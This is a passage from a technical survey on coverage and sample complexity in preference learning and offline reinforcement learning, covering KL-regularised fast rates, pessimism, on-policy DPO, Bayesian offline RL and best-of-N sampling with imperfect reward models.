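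Other papers question which part of RLHF accounts for its advantage. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, 2026) attributes much of iterative methods' advantage to their explicit preference model, which an offline method can also train and then distil into the policy. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) constructs a case in which RLHF and DPO return the same policy, but a version of DPO that compares fresh samples from the current policy finds a better one. An explicit reward model cannot explain the improvement in that case, because RLHF has one and does no better than standard DPO.

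*Beyond RLHF* (2025) assumes that preferences reveal the probabilities of an ideal language model, and it changes the measure of success to the KL divergence from that model to the learned one. This divergence averages over the ideal model's responses, so the data need to cover those responses only well enough to limit the candidate policies' errors on them. The coverage coefficient can be finite even when the largest density ratio is infinite. In this framework, an objective close to RLHF has a better guarantee than one close to DPO, but both proofs require every candidate's log probabilities to stay within a fixed range of their average for each prompt. That assumption excludes policies like the one in Song and colleagues' counterexample, which moves probability to a response that π_ref never produces.

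## Faster rates under KL regularisation and with fresh data

If success means high reward alone, the KL penalty is too weak to stop a learner from exploiting errors in its reward model. Several papers since 2024 measure success by the penalised return instead,

J_β(π) = E_π[r⋆] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The best policy under the KL-regularised objective spreads its probability over many responses, and a small error in the rewards changes it only slightly. The number of samples needed to come within ε of its value under that objective can then fall from order 1/ε² to order 1/ε.

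### Why the loss is quadratic

As in the derivation of DPO, the best policy for a single prompt is π⋆(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r⋆(y)/β)/Z. Solving for r⋆ and substituting the result into J_β gives

J_β(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π⋆),

so the loss of any policy is exactly β KL(π ‖ π⋆). Now suppose the learner fits a reward model r̂ with error e = r̂ − r⋆ and returns the best policy for r̂. That policy is proportional to π⋆ exp(e/β). Let π_t be proportional to π⋆ exp(te/β), so that π_t moves from π⋆ to the learned policy π̂ as t goes from 0 to 1. The second derivative of the log normalising constant along this path is the variance of e/β, and integrating gives

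J_β(π⋆) − J_β(π̂) = (1/β) ∫₀¹ t Var_{π_t}(e) dt = (1/(2β)) Var_{π_t}(e) for some t between 0 and 1.

There is no term linear in e, because J_β is flat to first order at its maximum.

For example, suppose two responses have equal rewards and equal probability under π_ref, and β = 0.5. If the reward model overrates one of them by 0.1, the learned policy chooses it 55% of the time and loses 0.0025. Halving the error cuts the loss to a quarter. Without the KL penalty, a learner that misjudges a reward difference by 0.1 can lose up to 0.1, and halving the error only halves this limit.

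A reward model fitted to n samples has a mean squared error of order 1/n on the data, so with enough coverage the loss is also of order 1/n. Earlier analyses, such as the one in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, gave only a 1/√n rate because they bounded the two averages in E_{π⋆}[r⋆ − r̂] + E_{π̂}[r̂ − r⋆] separately. When the reward error r̂ − r⋆ is small, π⋆ and π̂ are close and the two averages nearly cancel.

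Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, were the first to prove the 1/ε rate for contextual bandits with this objective. They also prove that any algorithm may need on the order of

min{ 1/(βε), 1/ε² }

samples, multiplied by the logarithm of the size of the reward class. The first term is the smaller one only when ε is below β. With β = 0.1 and rewards between 0 and 1, the fast rate therefore begins once the loss is below a tenth of the reward range.

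### The density ratio behind the rate

The variance in the loss formula is an average under π_t, while the data usually come from π_ref. If all candidate rewards lie between 0 and 1, every policy the learner might return, and every π_t, satisfies

exp(−1/β) ≤ π(y)/π_ref(y) ≤ exp(1/β).

All-policy coverage therefore holds automatically, but its constant is about 7 at β = 0.5, 22,000 at β = 0.1 and 485 million at β = 0.05. A proof that relies only on this coverage gives a sample bound that includes this factor.

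Zhao, Ye and colleagues replace the factor with a coverage coefficient D². For any two candidate reward functions, the squared difference at any single response is at most D² times the average squared difference on the data. For linear rewards, D² is at most the largest value of φᵀΣ_D⁻¹φ, which a well-designed dataset can reduce to the number of features. With offline data alone, the quadratic loss then gives a sample requirement of order D²/(βε), up to the logarithm of the class size. For preference data, the condition allows a separate constant shift in reward for each prompt, and the sample requirement gains a factor of e^B if rewards range from 0 to B.

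This is still an all-policy condition, since it covers every response. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, weaken it to single-policy coverage with a pessimistic reward estimate. They fit the rewards by least squares, subtract a penalty large enough to make e negative or zero everywhere, and return the best policy for the lowered rewards. As t grows, π_t then moves probability away from the responses with the largest underestimates, so the average of e² under π_t can only fall. Its highest value is at t = 0, which gives

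J_β(π⋆) − J_β(π̂) ≤ (1/β) E_{π⋆}[e²].

The data now need to cover only π⋆. The number of samples required is of order D²_{π⋆}/(βε), where D²_{π⋆} is the pointwise coefficient averaged over the responses of π⋆. The proof assumes that the reward class contains r⋆ and that π_ref produced the data. A lower bound of order min{1/(βε), 1/ε²}·C, where C is the largest value of π⋆/π_ref, shows that coverage must multiply the rate rather than add to it.

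The two coefficients in these bounds differ. Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, close the gap for S contexts and A actions. A pessimistic learner's loss is of order

SAC/(βn) if n is above SAC/β², and √(SAC/n) if n is below it,

and no algorithm can do better by more than logarithmic factors, apart from very small samples. Both expressions equal β at the switch. With 100 contexts, ten actions, C = 5 and β = 0.1, the switch comes at 500,000 samples. Ten times as much data would then reduce the loss from 0.1 to 0.01, compared with 0.03 at the slow rate.

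The corresponding bound without a penalty has no factor of A, because C has a different meaning there. Suppose π_ref is uniform over twelve actions, four of which are tied for best. Without a penalty, the learner can aim for any one of the four, which gives a density ratio of 12. With even a very weak KL penalty, the best policy splits its probability evenly among the four, so C is only 3.

*Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) proves the 1/ε rate for a pessimistic algorithm under forward-KL regularisation, which averages the log ratio over responses from π_ref.

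With a chi-squared penalty, Zhao, Ji and colleagues need neither pessimism nor a coverage coefficient. An error e(y) in the reward then changes the probability of y by about π_ref(y)e(y)/β, up to a common shift, whereas with the KL penalty the change would be about π⋆(y)e(y)/β. The loss therefore depends on the squared error under π_ref, which the regression makes small. The penalty lowers the target, because even the best penalised policy makes little use of good responses that the data barely contain. The learner can therefore come close to that policy without finding those responses.

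### Learning without pessimism

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* drops the confidence bounds altogether. The learner fits rewards to the comparisons by maximum likelihood and returns the best KL-penalised policy for the fitted rewards. "Greedy" here means that the learner trusts its estimate, and the policy itself remains random. For Bradley-Terry rewards between 0 and 1, the number of comparisons needed is at most

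(6/β) exp(2/β + 1) C_ref log(|G|/δ)/ε,

where G is the reward class and C_ref measures how well the data cover pairs of responses drawn from π_ref. If π_ref produced the data, C_ref is about 1. The paper describes this as single-policy coverage, but the exponential factor does the work of covering every other policy. With 1,100 candidate reward functions, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 1.8 million comparisons at β = 0.5 and 79 trillion at β = 0.1. For general preferences without rewards, the exponential factor rises to exp(8/β).

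Part of this disadvantage is real. Suppose responses a and b both have reward 0, β = 0.1, and π_ref chooses b with probability 0.0001. About 90% of datasets with 1,000 scored responses do not contain b, so a fitted model may give it any reward, including 1. The greedy learner would then choose b 69% of the time and lose 0.57, all from the KL penalty. A pessimistic learner would give b the lowest possible reward and stay close to π_ref, which is the optimal policy π⋆ here. The data therefore cover π⋆ perfectly, yet the greedy learner needs around 10,000 samples for b to appear once. In general, a response can cause this kind of loss if its probability under π_ref is above about exp(−1/β).

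The paper's simulations do not test this dependence. They use online learning with six actions and β = 1, where exp(1/β) is only 2.7. In these simulations, greedy sampling accumulates slightly more loss than methods that add an exploration bonus. There is also little to learn at β = 1, because by Hoeffding's lemma the reference policy is always within 1/(8β) of the best penalised return, or 0.125 here.

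*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) uses another measure of success: the true reward of the response that the fitted reward model ranks highest, as if the policy ran at temperature zero. Under this measure, the expected loss falls exponentially in the number of comparisons, so log(1/ε) comparisons, up to a constant factor, are enough to reduce it to ε. If the learner keeps collecting comparisons with its current policy, the total loss over all rounds stays bounded.

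The result requires the fitted class to be compact and contain the true reward. Every function in the class must also rank one response above all others by at least a fixed margin. A reward function that picks the wrong response then predicts the comparisons worse than the true reward does by at least some amount g, and the chance of selecting it falls exponentially with n. For pairwise comparisons, the rate is g²/(128(log 2 + 2B)²), where B bounds the rewards. With B = 1 and g = 0.01, reducing the bound on this chance by a factor of e takes about 9 million comparisons. The rate depends on coverage through g. If two reward functions disagree only about a response with probability p, g is at most proportional to p.

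In Kang's offline simulation, an exponential curve fits the loss better than a 1/n curve for up to 1,000 comparisons, with R² values on a log scale of 0.88 for the exponential and 0.66 for 1/n. The reference policy chooses uniformly among six actions, so coverage is good. The true reward has a margin of 0.27, but the fitted class includes a function that rates all six actions equally, so the simulation does not meet the theorem's assumptions.

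### Several steps

*Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (Hao, Jiang and Qiu, 2026) extends the fast rate to finite processes with S states, A actions and H steps, where a KL penalty applies at every step. Q-learning updates one state-action pair at a time as it reads through the logged trajectories, whereas fitted Q-iteration runs a full regression each round.

When the behaviour policy differs from the reference policy π_ref, coverage needs an explicit assumption that the occupancy of the best penalised policy is at most C times that of the data at each step. The best penalised policy keeps some probability on every action that π_ref might take, so the behaviour policy must also take all of those actions in the states the best policy visits.

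Without pessimism, the number of transitions needed is of order

e^{H(H+1)/β} H⁸SAC/(βε),

up to logarithms. The exponential factor is about 10 trillion for H = 5 and β = 1. It comes from comparing the learned policy with the best one by density ratios, both when errors pass from one step to the next and when they turn into a loss of return. A pessimistic version keeps every Q-estimate below the true value and never lets it decrease, which makes these comparisons unnecessary. Its requirement is H⁷SAC/(βε).

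Raising β to about H² would also control the exponential factor, but Hao and colleagues warn that this can make the problem trivial. At β = H(H + 1), for example, the reference policy is within 1/8 of the best penalised return before the learner has seen any data, even though the total reward can be as high as H.

Without a KL penalty, pessimistic learners need H⁴SC/ε² transitions. The regularised and unregularised objectives are not directly comparable, but if C were the same for both, the fast bound with the penalty would be smaller only when ε is below β/(H³A). With ten steps, four actions and β = 0.1, that threshold is 0.000025, for returns of up to 10.

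The table leaves out constants and logarithms, including the logarithm of the class size. Rewards lie between 0 and 1.

| Result | Pessimism | Coverage | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao, Ye and colleagues, fixed data | No | D², all responses | D²/(βε) |
| Zhao, Ji and colleagues, KL penalty | Yes | D²_{π⋆}, best policy | D²_{π⋆}/(βε) |
| Zhao, Ji and colleagues, chi-squared penalty | No | None | 1/(βε) |
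| Ji and colleagues, for ε below β | Yes | C, best policy | SAC/(βε) |
| *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* | No | Reference policy | exp(2/β)/(βε) |
| Hao and colleagues | No | C, best policy | e^{H(H+1)/β}H⁸SAC/(βε) |
| Hao and colleagues | Yes | C, best policy | H⁷SAC/(βε) |

### Fresh data

A learner that can collect new labels can also use them to correct its mistakes. In the example with responses a and b, the greedy policy chooses b 69% of the time, so the next batch of 1,000 responses would contain b about 690 times, and the labels for those responses would expose the error.

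Zhao, Ye and colleagues prove that one such correction can be enough. Their learner first takes about D²/β² samples from π_ref, which brings the reward error below β for every response. The resulting policy has a density ratio of at most e⁴ (about 55) to any policy that matters afterwards. The learner then takes about 1/(βε) samples from that policy and refits the rewards on all the data. Coverage therefore adds a term to the sample requirement instead of multiplying it. With D² = 100, β = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, each stage needs 10,000 samples, ignoring constants and logarithms, whereas the fixed-data bound is a million.

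Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) show in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* that ordinary DPO gains in the same way when it is repeated with fresh data. In each round, the current model generates pairs of responses, an annotator labels them, and DPO fits a new policy to this batch alone. The policy class consists of policies proportional to π_ref exp(θᵀφ) and contains the target policy, which has parameter θ⋆. Coverage is measured by a relative condition number for features centred within each prompt. If the current parameter is within a distance r of θ⋆, this number is at most e^{2r}, so each improvement in the policy makes the next batch more informative.

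The error bound after each round is proportional to √(C(r)/n), where r is the previous error, C(r) is the worst coverage at that distance, and n is the batch size. Suppose C(r) = e^{2r}, the starting distance is 4, and the batch size makes the first bound equal to 1. The next three rounds reduce the bound to 0.05, 0.019 and 0.019. Drawing all four batches from the original model would give a bound of 0.5. Once C(r) is close to 1, more rounds of the same size barely reduce the bound, and further progress requires larger batches.

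To bring the parameter error down to ε, on-policy DPO needs about

R²/ε² + C log(R/ε)

comparisons, where R bounds the size of θ⋆ and C is the initial coverage. Kim and colleagues prove that in the worst case any method restricted to samples from π_ref needs on the order of C/ε². With C = 10,000, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, that is about 40,000 comparisons against a million. Both methods need about C comparisons before they learn anything, so fresh data do not remove the initial cost of poor coverage. The KL loss is roughly the square of the parameter error, which means that the offline method also has a 1/n rate, multiplied by C.

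The theorem assumes that the annotator follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly, that rewards are bounded, and that every feature direction varies under the target policy. A variant removes the last assumption and the dependence on C by drawing half of each batch from a distribution designed in advance. It finishes in two rounds, but computing that distribution requires a separate optimisation for every prompt.

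Kim and colleagues compared the two forms of DPO on summarisation with a model of about 1.4 billion parameters. A larger reward model provided the labels. On-policy DPO kept improving over five rounds, while DPO trained for five passes over the first round's data levelled off early and then got worse. They also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on general chat and measured length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0:

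| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Initial model | 32.0% |
| Off-policy DPO, three passes | 41.3% |
| On-policy DPO, round 1 | 39.8% |
| On-policy DPO, round 2 | 43.2% |
| On-policy DPO, round 3 | 45.4% |

These results agree with the theory but do not isolate the effect of coverage. In the summarisation experiment, the on-policy method received five times as many labelled pairs, which may explain some of its advantage.

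The penalty also has to be measured from the original model. REBEL, a method that fits differences in reward scores, instead penalises KL divergence from the previous round's policy. After K exact rounds, its policy is proportional to π_ref exp(Kr/β), so as K grows, all the probability goes to the response with the highest score. In the chat experiment, REBEL's win rate peaked at 43.8% in round 3 and fell to 42.9% by round 5. A corrected version, which subtracts part of the reward already learned, was still improving in round 5, when it reached 44.1%.

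### Whether pessimism is still necessary

For a fixed and fairly large β, a greedy learner achieves the same dependence on ε as a pessimistic one. This follows mainly from the change of target, as converting the guarantee back to ordinary reward shows. If a comparator has a density ratio of at most C to π_ref, its KL divergence is at most log C, and therefore

J(π_cp) − J(π̂) ≤ [ J_β(π⋆) − J_β(π̂) ] + β log C.

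To make the right-hand side at most ε, we can set β = ε/(2 log C) and bring the penalised loss below ε/2. The requirement 1/(βε) then becomes 2 log C/ε², so the fast rate disappears. The greedy learner's factor of exp(2/β) becomes C^{4/ε}, which is 10⁸⁰ for C = 100 and ε = 0.1. For the same guarantee, a pessimistic learner in an ordinary bandit needs about C/ε² = 10,000 samples, again leaving out constants and logarithms.

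Developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, according to Kim and colleagues. In that range exp(1/β) is at least 22,000, so the existing guarantees for greedy learning from fixed data offer little assurance. There is therefore still reason to use pessimism when fresh labels cannot be collected.

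## Experiments that vary or measure coverage

Because C_π depends on an unknown occupancy, experimenters can rarely measure it. They use proxies instead, and every proxy leaves something out:

| Proxy for coverage | What it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the dataset (random, mixed or expert behaviour) | A record of how the data arose | Which states the comparator visits |
| Number of distinct state-action pairs | The logged data | Whether those pairs matter for a good policy |
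| Disagreement between separately trained models | An ensemble of models | Errors that all the models share |
| KL divergence from π_ref | Samples from the policy and log probabilities from both models | Large density ratios on unlikely responses |
| Success rate of N sampled responses | A way to check answers | Correct answers reached by bad reasoning |

Researchers can measure coverage more directly in language models than in robots, because with access to two models they can compute the ratio of their probabilities for a given response. But the best policy for the task is usually unknown, so its coverage is also unknown.

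### Changing the dataset in control tasks

In 2021 Ruosong Wang, Yifan Wu, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Sham Kakade tested whether good features make offline learning stable in practice. They took features from neural networks pre-trained on the same task and varied how much the data differed from what the policy of interest would generate. Errors grew substantially unless the difference was very small. This result agrees with the lower bounds for linear value functions, but the experiment cannot show which assumption failed, because the features may violate realizability as well as completeness.

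Kajetan Schweighofer and colleagues compared algorithms across datasets that differed in the average return of their trajectories and the number of distinct state-action pairs. Variants of deep Q-networks needed many distinct pairs to perform well. When the average return was high, plain imitation did about as well as the best offline algorithms, or better.

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) reviews two related results. Denis Yarats and colleagues (2022) found that ordinary off-policy learning could beat pessimistic methods on diverse data collected by agents exploring without a task reward. Another group made a pessimistic algorithm optimistic, and it worked well on one dataset of random behaviour but worse on the benchmark's other tasks. These results fit the division between all-policy and single-policy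 guarantees, since pessimism matters less when the data are broad.

At the other extreme, the data come from an expert, and the learner could simply imitate. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, compare the two approaches for tasks in which the total reward of an episode is at most 1, such as those that end in success or failure. With S states, N logged steps and H = 1/(1 − γ), their bounds on suboptimality are, up to constants and logarithms,

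(C⋆ − 1)H/2 + SH/N for imitation, and √(C⋆SH/N) + C⋆SH/N for pessimistic value iteration.

With 1,000 states, H = 100 and ten million steps of perfect expert data (C⋆ = 1), the bound is 0.01 for imitation and 0.11 for the pessimistic learner. At C⋆ = 1.01, the bound for imitation rises to 0.51, and more data cannot bring it below 0.5, while the pessimistic learner's bound barely changes. Coefficients slightly above 1 are realistic because human experts make occasional mistakes and the starting states may change between data collection and use.

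Both expressions in this comparison are upper bounds, so imitation may do much better than 0.51. At C⋆ = 1, no algorithm can improve on the order SH/N in the worst case, so offline learning can have an advantage only if the task has further structure, such as when the choice of action matters in only a few states.

In experiments on grid worlds, robotic manipulation, maze navigation and Atari games, Kumar and colleagues found that offline methods could significantly outperform imitation when rewards were sparse or the data was noisy. They tuned the methods carefully, which may have affected the result. Several earlier studies had found that imitation did better on both expert and suboptimal data, and one found that it does better when the experimenter can test only a few policies in the real environment.

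### Averaging over models

The pessimistic learners in these comparisons guard against the worst model that fits the data. Ni and colleagues instead maximise the average return over a posterior distribution of models, and let the policy depend on everything observed so far in the episode. The policy can then try an unfamiliar action and abandon it if the result is poor.

Their simplest example has two arms and 100 rounds. The dataset contains only the first arm, which gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5. A learner with a large enough penalty for uncertainty always chooses that arm and averages 0.5 per round. The Bayesian learner tries the second arm before committing. It does slightly worse than the pessimistic learner if the second arm is inferior and much better if it is superior. If the second arm's success rate is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, a learner that knew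 the rate would average 0.625, so exploring can gain up to 0.125 per round on average. When the second arm is better, the optimal policy's concentrability coefficient is infinite, so single-policy guarantees are vacuous.

To analyse this approach, Ni and colleagues define a Bayesian concentrability coefficient. For a candidate model m, let A_D(m) be the average over the data of the squared total variation distance between the model's predictions and the truth, where a prediction covers both the reward and the next state. Let A_π(m) be the same average over the state-action pairs that π would visit in m. The worst-case and Bayesian coefficients are

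C_worst(π) = max over m of A_π(m)/A_D(m) and C_Bayes(π) = E[A_π(m)] / E[A_D(m)],

where the maximum is over all models consistent with the data and the expectations are over the posterior. C_Bayes is a weighted average of the individual ratios, with weights proportional to A_D(m). It therefore never exceeds the largest ratio among the models in the posterior.

The difference can be infinite. Suppose the posterior gives 90% probability to a model with small errors everywhere, A_π = A_D = 0.01. The other 10% goes to a model that is exactly right on the data but wrong elsewhere, with A_π = 0.5 and A_D = 0. The second model makes C_worst infinite, while

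C_Bayes = (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.01) = 6.6.

A finite coefficient is less reassuring here than it looks, because C_Bayes depends on the posterior and the posterior changes as data accumulate. If more data reduce the first model's errors to 0.0001 but contain nothing that rules out the second model, C_Bayes rises to 557. The suboptimality bound of Ni and colleagues is of order

(r_max/(1 − γ)²) √( max{C_Bayes(π⋆), C_Bayes(π_B)} log(|M|/δ) / n ),

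where r_max bounds the size of a reward, M is the set of models and π_B is the learned policy. If the coefficient grows in proportion to n, as it does in this example, the bound never shrinks. The bound also requires coverage of the learned policy, which single-policy guarantees avoid.

Ni and colleagues state that C_worst never exceeds the largest density ratio. Uehara and Sun proved this for a coefficient that averages over the states π visits in the true process, but the bound can fail when the average is over the states π visits in the model m. For example, suppose the data are split equally between states 1 and 2, and π actually moves from state 1 to state 2 and stays there, so no density ratio exceeds 2. If a model sends π from state 1 to an unseen state with probability 0.01 and is completely wrong about what happens there, its ratio A_π/A_D is 180 at γ = 0.9. This does not affect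 the comparison between C_Bayes and C_worst.

They also prove that the Bayesian learner can beat the pessimistic one by a definite margin, but only for one constructed dataset, set of models and posterior, where the advantage holds with positive probability.

### Results on 33 datasets

The practical algorithm, NEUBAY, trains 100 neural-network models of the environment and treats them as samples from the posterior. Each simulated episode uses a single model and continues from a point in a logged trajectory. The episode stops if the models' disagreement about a state-action pair exceeds the largest disagreement on any pair in the dataset. NEUBAY thus uses disagreement as a proxy for coverage to decide when to stop simulating, and does not subtract it from the reward.

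Many earlier algorithms simulate only 1 to 20 steps because prediction errors compound. Ni and colleagues argue that short simulations are harmful without pessimism. After H simulated steps, the learner uses its own value estimate for the rest of the episode, which tends to be too high for unfamiliar actions. This estimate has weight γ^H in the target for the first step. At γ = 0.99, that is 0.95 after 5 steps, 0.53 after 64 and 0.006 after 512.

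The authors tested NEUBAY on simulated robots that walk, manipulate objects with a hand or navigate mazes. Scores are on a scale where 0 corresponds to random behaviour and 100 to an expert:

| Benchmark | Datasets | NEUBAY | Pessimistic method used for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL locomotion | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Adroit hand | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| AntMaze | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

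NEUBAY is compared with the best baseline on locomotion and the best model-based baseline on the other two benchmarks. It scored close to the baseline on D4RL locomotion but far behind on AntMaze. It had the highest average score on seven datasets, and its lead was statistically significant on three of them.

Ni and colleagues then grouped the datasets by quality and coverage. NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets, 5 of 7 with medium quality and moderate coverage, and only 3 of 15 with medium quality and narrow coverage. The weak results on narrow data agree with the theory, which gives no guarantee there for a learner without pessimism. But the groups are based on where the datasets came from rather than on measured density ratios, and five of the 15 narrow datasets are mazes, which are also difficult because rewards are sparse and contacts are hard to predict.

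A cleaner test of pessimism adds an uncertainty penalty to NEUBAY and leaves everything else unchanged. On D4RL locomotion, small penalties left the average score at about 80, and the largest reduced it to 57.4. The effect varied widely by dataset, and no single penalty suited them all. A penalty raised the score on one medium-quality Hopper dataset from 54.2 to 105.8, while heavy penalties significantly worsened performance on six of eight low-quality datasets.

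Simulation length mattered more. When NEUBAY stopped simulations at the 90th percentile of disagreement instead of the maximum, its average score on D4RL locomotion fell from 80.1 to 22.5, and its value estimates were far too high. Removing the memory that the policy needs in order to adapt made less difference. The score went from 80.1 to 75.8 on D4RL locomotion and from 64.7 to 66.8 on NeoRL. Performance did collapse on the mazes without memory, but the locomotion results suggest that much of NEUBAY's success on locomotion does not come from the adaptation that motivates the theory.

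The paper chose two settings for each dataset by the policy's return in the true environment and reported the best results. The competing methods follow the same practice. The scores therefore measure how well a method can do when its policies can be tested in that environment, which a purely offline learner can't count on.

ADM-v2, a 2026 algorithm, simulates whole episodes of up to 1,000 steps and keeps the uncertainty penalty. Ni and colleagues report that its long simulations help most when the penalty is strong and can do harm when it is weak, so simulation length and penalty strength need to be tuned together.

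### Online and offline preference training

In preference learning, training on fresh samples tends to beat training on a fixed set of comparisons. In 2024, Yunhao Tang and colleagues tested several explanations for this gap, including the coverage and quality of the fixed data, the form of the loss and the size of the model, and found none sufficient. To test coverage, they trained an offline learner on the responses that an online run had generated, and the gap remained. According to Song and colleagues, Tang's team concluded that sampling from the current policy is indispensable.

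Coverage alone does not easily explain this result. If a dataset pools K equally large batches, its density ratio for any policy is at most K times the ratio for the batch that covers that policy best. The pooled responses should therefore cover good policies nearly as well as the online run did. Something else must contribute, perhaps the way optimisation responds to the order of the data.

Song and colleagues use their HyPO algorithm to test a narrower idea from their separation theorem, that DPO fails because nothing controls its behaviour on responses outside the data. Each training step combines the DPO loss with a KL penalty estimated from the current model's responses, which need no labels or reward model.

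The first experiment used Reddit posts and summaries of at most 53 tokens. GPT-4 judged the summaries, and the table gives averages over three runs:

| Model size | Method | Win rate | KL divergence from π_ref |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion parameters | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

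HyPO also drifted less than DPO when training continued for five passes over the data. HyPO penalises KL divergence, so a lower value is expected, and its better win rate is more informative. That win rate was still lower than that of PPO, a standard algorithm for full reinforcement learning with a reward model.

These measurements also allow a rare check on the size of a coverage coefficient. By Jensen's inequality, the average density ratio C^π = E_π[π/π_ref] is at least e^KL. For the smaller model, this gives a C^π of at least 3 × 10¹⁹ after DPO and 6 × 10¹¹ after HyPO. An average factor of 1.7 per token over 53 tokens is enough to reach the second figure. A guarantee that depends on the learned policy's coverage is useless at either value. The experiment supports the theory's claim that controlling drift helps, but the theorem's bound cannot explain why either model works as well as it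 does.

For general chat, Song and colleagues fine-tuned the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 26.0% before training, 28.4% after DPO and 30.7% after HyPO. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of 10, DPO lowered the average from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09. The two methods differed by only 0.2 points on average across five benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning.

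### How well a base model covers good responses

Coverage can also describe the model itself. In best-of-N sampling, a language model generates N responses and a checker or reward model selects one. The base model π_ref corresponds to the behaviour policy, since a good response can be selected only if π_ref generates it.

Suppose π_ref answers a question correctly with probability p. The probability that N independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^N, which for p = 1% is 37% at N = 100 and 5% at N = 300. Let π be the policy that samples only from π_ref's correct responses. It makes each of them 1/p times as likely, so its density ratio relative to π_ref is 100 in this example. This ratio is also the average number of samples from π_ref needed to find a correct answer.

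Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, extend this to policies whose density ratio varies between responses. Their coverage profile is

Cov_N(π) = Pr_{y∼π}[ π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) ≥ N ],

the probability that a response from π is at least N times more likely under π than under π_ref. C_π is the largest ratio, so the profile is zero for every N above C_π. To see the link with sampling, draw responses from π_ref and accept each with a probability proportional to its density ratio, capped at N. About N draws produce one accepted response, and the accepted responses follow π except where the ratio exceeds N. Best-of-N with a reliable checker does at least as well, so with a number of samples of order N, its success rate falls short of π's by about Cov_N(π). Chen and colleagues also prove a converse, that good coverage is necessary for best-of-N to succeed.

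Developers usually judge a pre-trained model by its cross-entropy, the average of −log π_ref(y | x) over the training distribution π_D. This equals the KL divergence from π_D to π_ref, the average of log(π_D/π_ref), plus a constant that is the same for every model. The coverage profile describes the upper tail of the same log ratio, which can be hard to predict from the average.

For example, suppose every response from π_D is correct, and consider two models. The first matches π_D on 99% of prompts. On the other 1%, it gives each token of a 1,000-token response 1/e of its probability under π_D, so the log ratio is 1,000 and the overall KL divergence is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. The second model gives every correct response e⁻⁸ times its probability under π_D and puts the remaining probability on wrong responses, so its KL divergence is 8. The second model has the lower cross-entropy, but with 100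 samples per prompt, the first produces at least one correct response on 99% of prompts and the second on about 3%.

The general bound Cov_N(π_D) ≤ KL/log(N/e) is often too weak to be useful. With a KL divergence of 20, it guarantees a coverage failure below 10% only for N above 10⁸⁷. The KL divergence over whole responses also tends to grow with their length. Chen and colleagues construct a model class with a single parameter in which any estimate from n examples has a KL divergence of at least H/(4n) with probability at least 1/4, where H is the number of tokens. For the same kind of class, they prove that the coverage failure of the maximum-likelihood model depends on H only logarithmically. Likelihood training strongly penalises a model that gives very low probability to responses in the data, so a model that covers many training examples poorly cannot have the highest likelihood. The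 proof assumes that the class contains π_D and that training finds the exact maximum.

To test this, they trained transformers to find paths in graphs, a task for which π_D is known and the density ratio can be computed. The KL divergence fell throughout training, but coverage sometimes got worse. The two measures predicted the success rate of N samples about equally well for small N, but coverage predicted it better for large N. At convergence, the KL divergence was proportional to problem length, while coverage did not depend on length. These experiments test the theory unusually directly, though on an artificial task.

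Nobody knows π_D for ordinary text, so Chen and colleagues propose a tournament between a model's checkpoints. For each checkpoint and each rival, they count the held-out responses to which the rival gives at least N times as much probability. They pick the checkpoint whose highest count against any rival is lowest. In the graph task, this chose better checkpoints for repeated sampling than minimising the KL divergence did.

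Coverage of full responses can still be too strict a measure, because a model may reach the right answer by reasoning that never appears in the data, and a checker that grades only the final answer would accept it. Exactly how much coverage reinforcement learning needs, as opposed to best-of-N sampling, is also unknown.

### Best-of-N with an imperfect reward model

A reliable checker can only benefit from more samples, but a reward model with errors can be misled by them. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse this case for a single prompt. Let ε be the root-mean-square error of the reward model on responses from π_ref, and let C be the average density ratio E_π[π/π_ref] of a comparator. With rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the loss relative to the comparator is at most

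C/N + √N ε.

The first term is the risk of not sampling a good enough response. The second follows from the argument for chi-squared penalties. Best-of-N returns any given response with at most N times its probability under π_ref, so it amplifies the reward model's root-mean-square error by at most a factor of √N.

With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the two terms are equal at N = 100 and add up to 0.2. At N = 10,000, the second term alone is 1, so the bound is vacuous. Huang and colleagues prove that, for any large N, best-of-N does lose on the order of √N ε on some problems. They also show that no choice of N makes the worst-case loss smaller than order ε^{2/3}, whereas the best possible loss for any method is of order √C ε, or about 0.03 in the example. Best-of-N comes close to this optimum only if the comparator's largest density ratio, and not just its average, is small.

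Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, applies the chi-squared penalty without retraining the model. The ideal policy under that penalty gives each response the probability

π_ref(y | x) · max{ (r̂(x, y) − λ)/β, 0 },

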